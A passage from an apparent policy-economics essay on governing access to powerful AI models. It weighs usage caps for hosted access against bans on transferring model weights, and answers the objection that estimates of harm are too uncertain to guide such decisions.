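The cap should rise faster if defenders repair flaws quickly and few approved customers misuse the model. It should end once foreigners can get the same ability from an open-weight model. If monitoring showed that customers were saving exploits faster than providers could detect it, this access would pose much of the danger of transferring the weights, and a temporary ban would be safer.

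### The objection that nobody can estimate the harm

Every step of this choice uses an estimate of harm, and critics can fairly call such estimates guesses. Kang quotes Baumol and Oates making the same complaint about pollution taxes in 1971. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100.

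In the weights example, suppose estimates of the chance of a $10,000 disaster run from 0.1% to 10%. The expected harm then ranges from $10 to $1,000. The break-even point of $750 lies inside that range, so more careful economics won't settle whether to release the model.

However, several parts of the choice require much less information. The comparison between a tax and a quota depends on how fast harm rises with sales, not on how large the harm is. Setting Kang's ceiling requires knowing the average harm, but not who causes it. A decision about weights requires only judging whether the expected harm exceeds the value of the sales.

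Governments make that judgement even when they refuse to estimate the harm, because they act as if expected harm is below $750 when they allow the transfer and above $750 when they ban it. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

The objection is most serious for weights, because a wrong approval can't be undone. When estimates of the harm fall on both sides of the break-even point and a few months of testing could narrow them, the government should usually wait. For hosted access, it can set a cap based on a rough guess and change it the next month.
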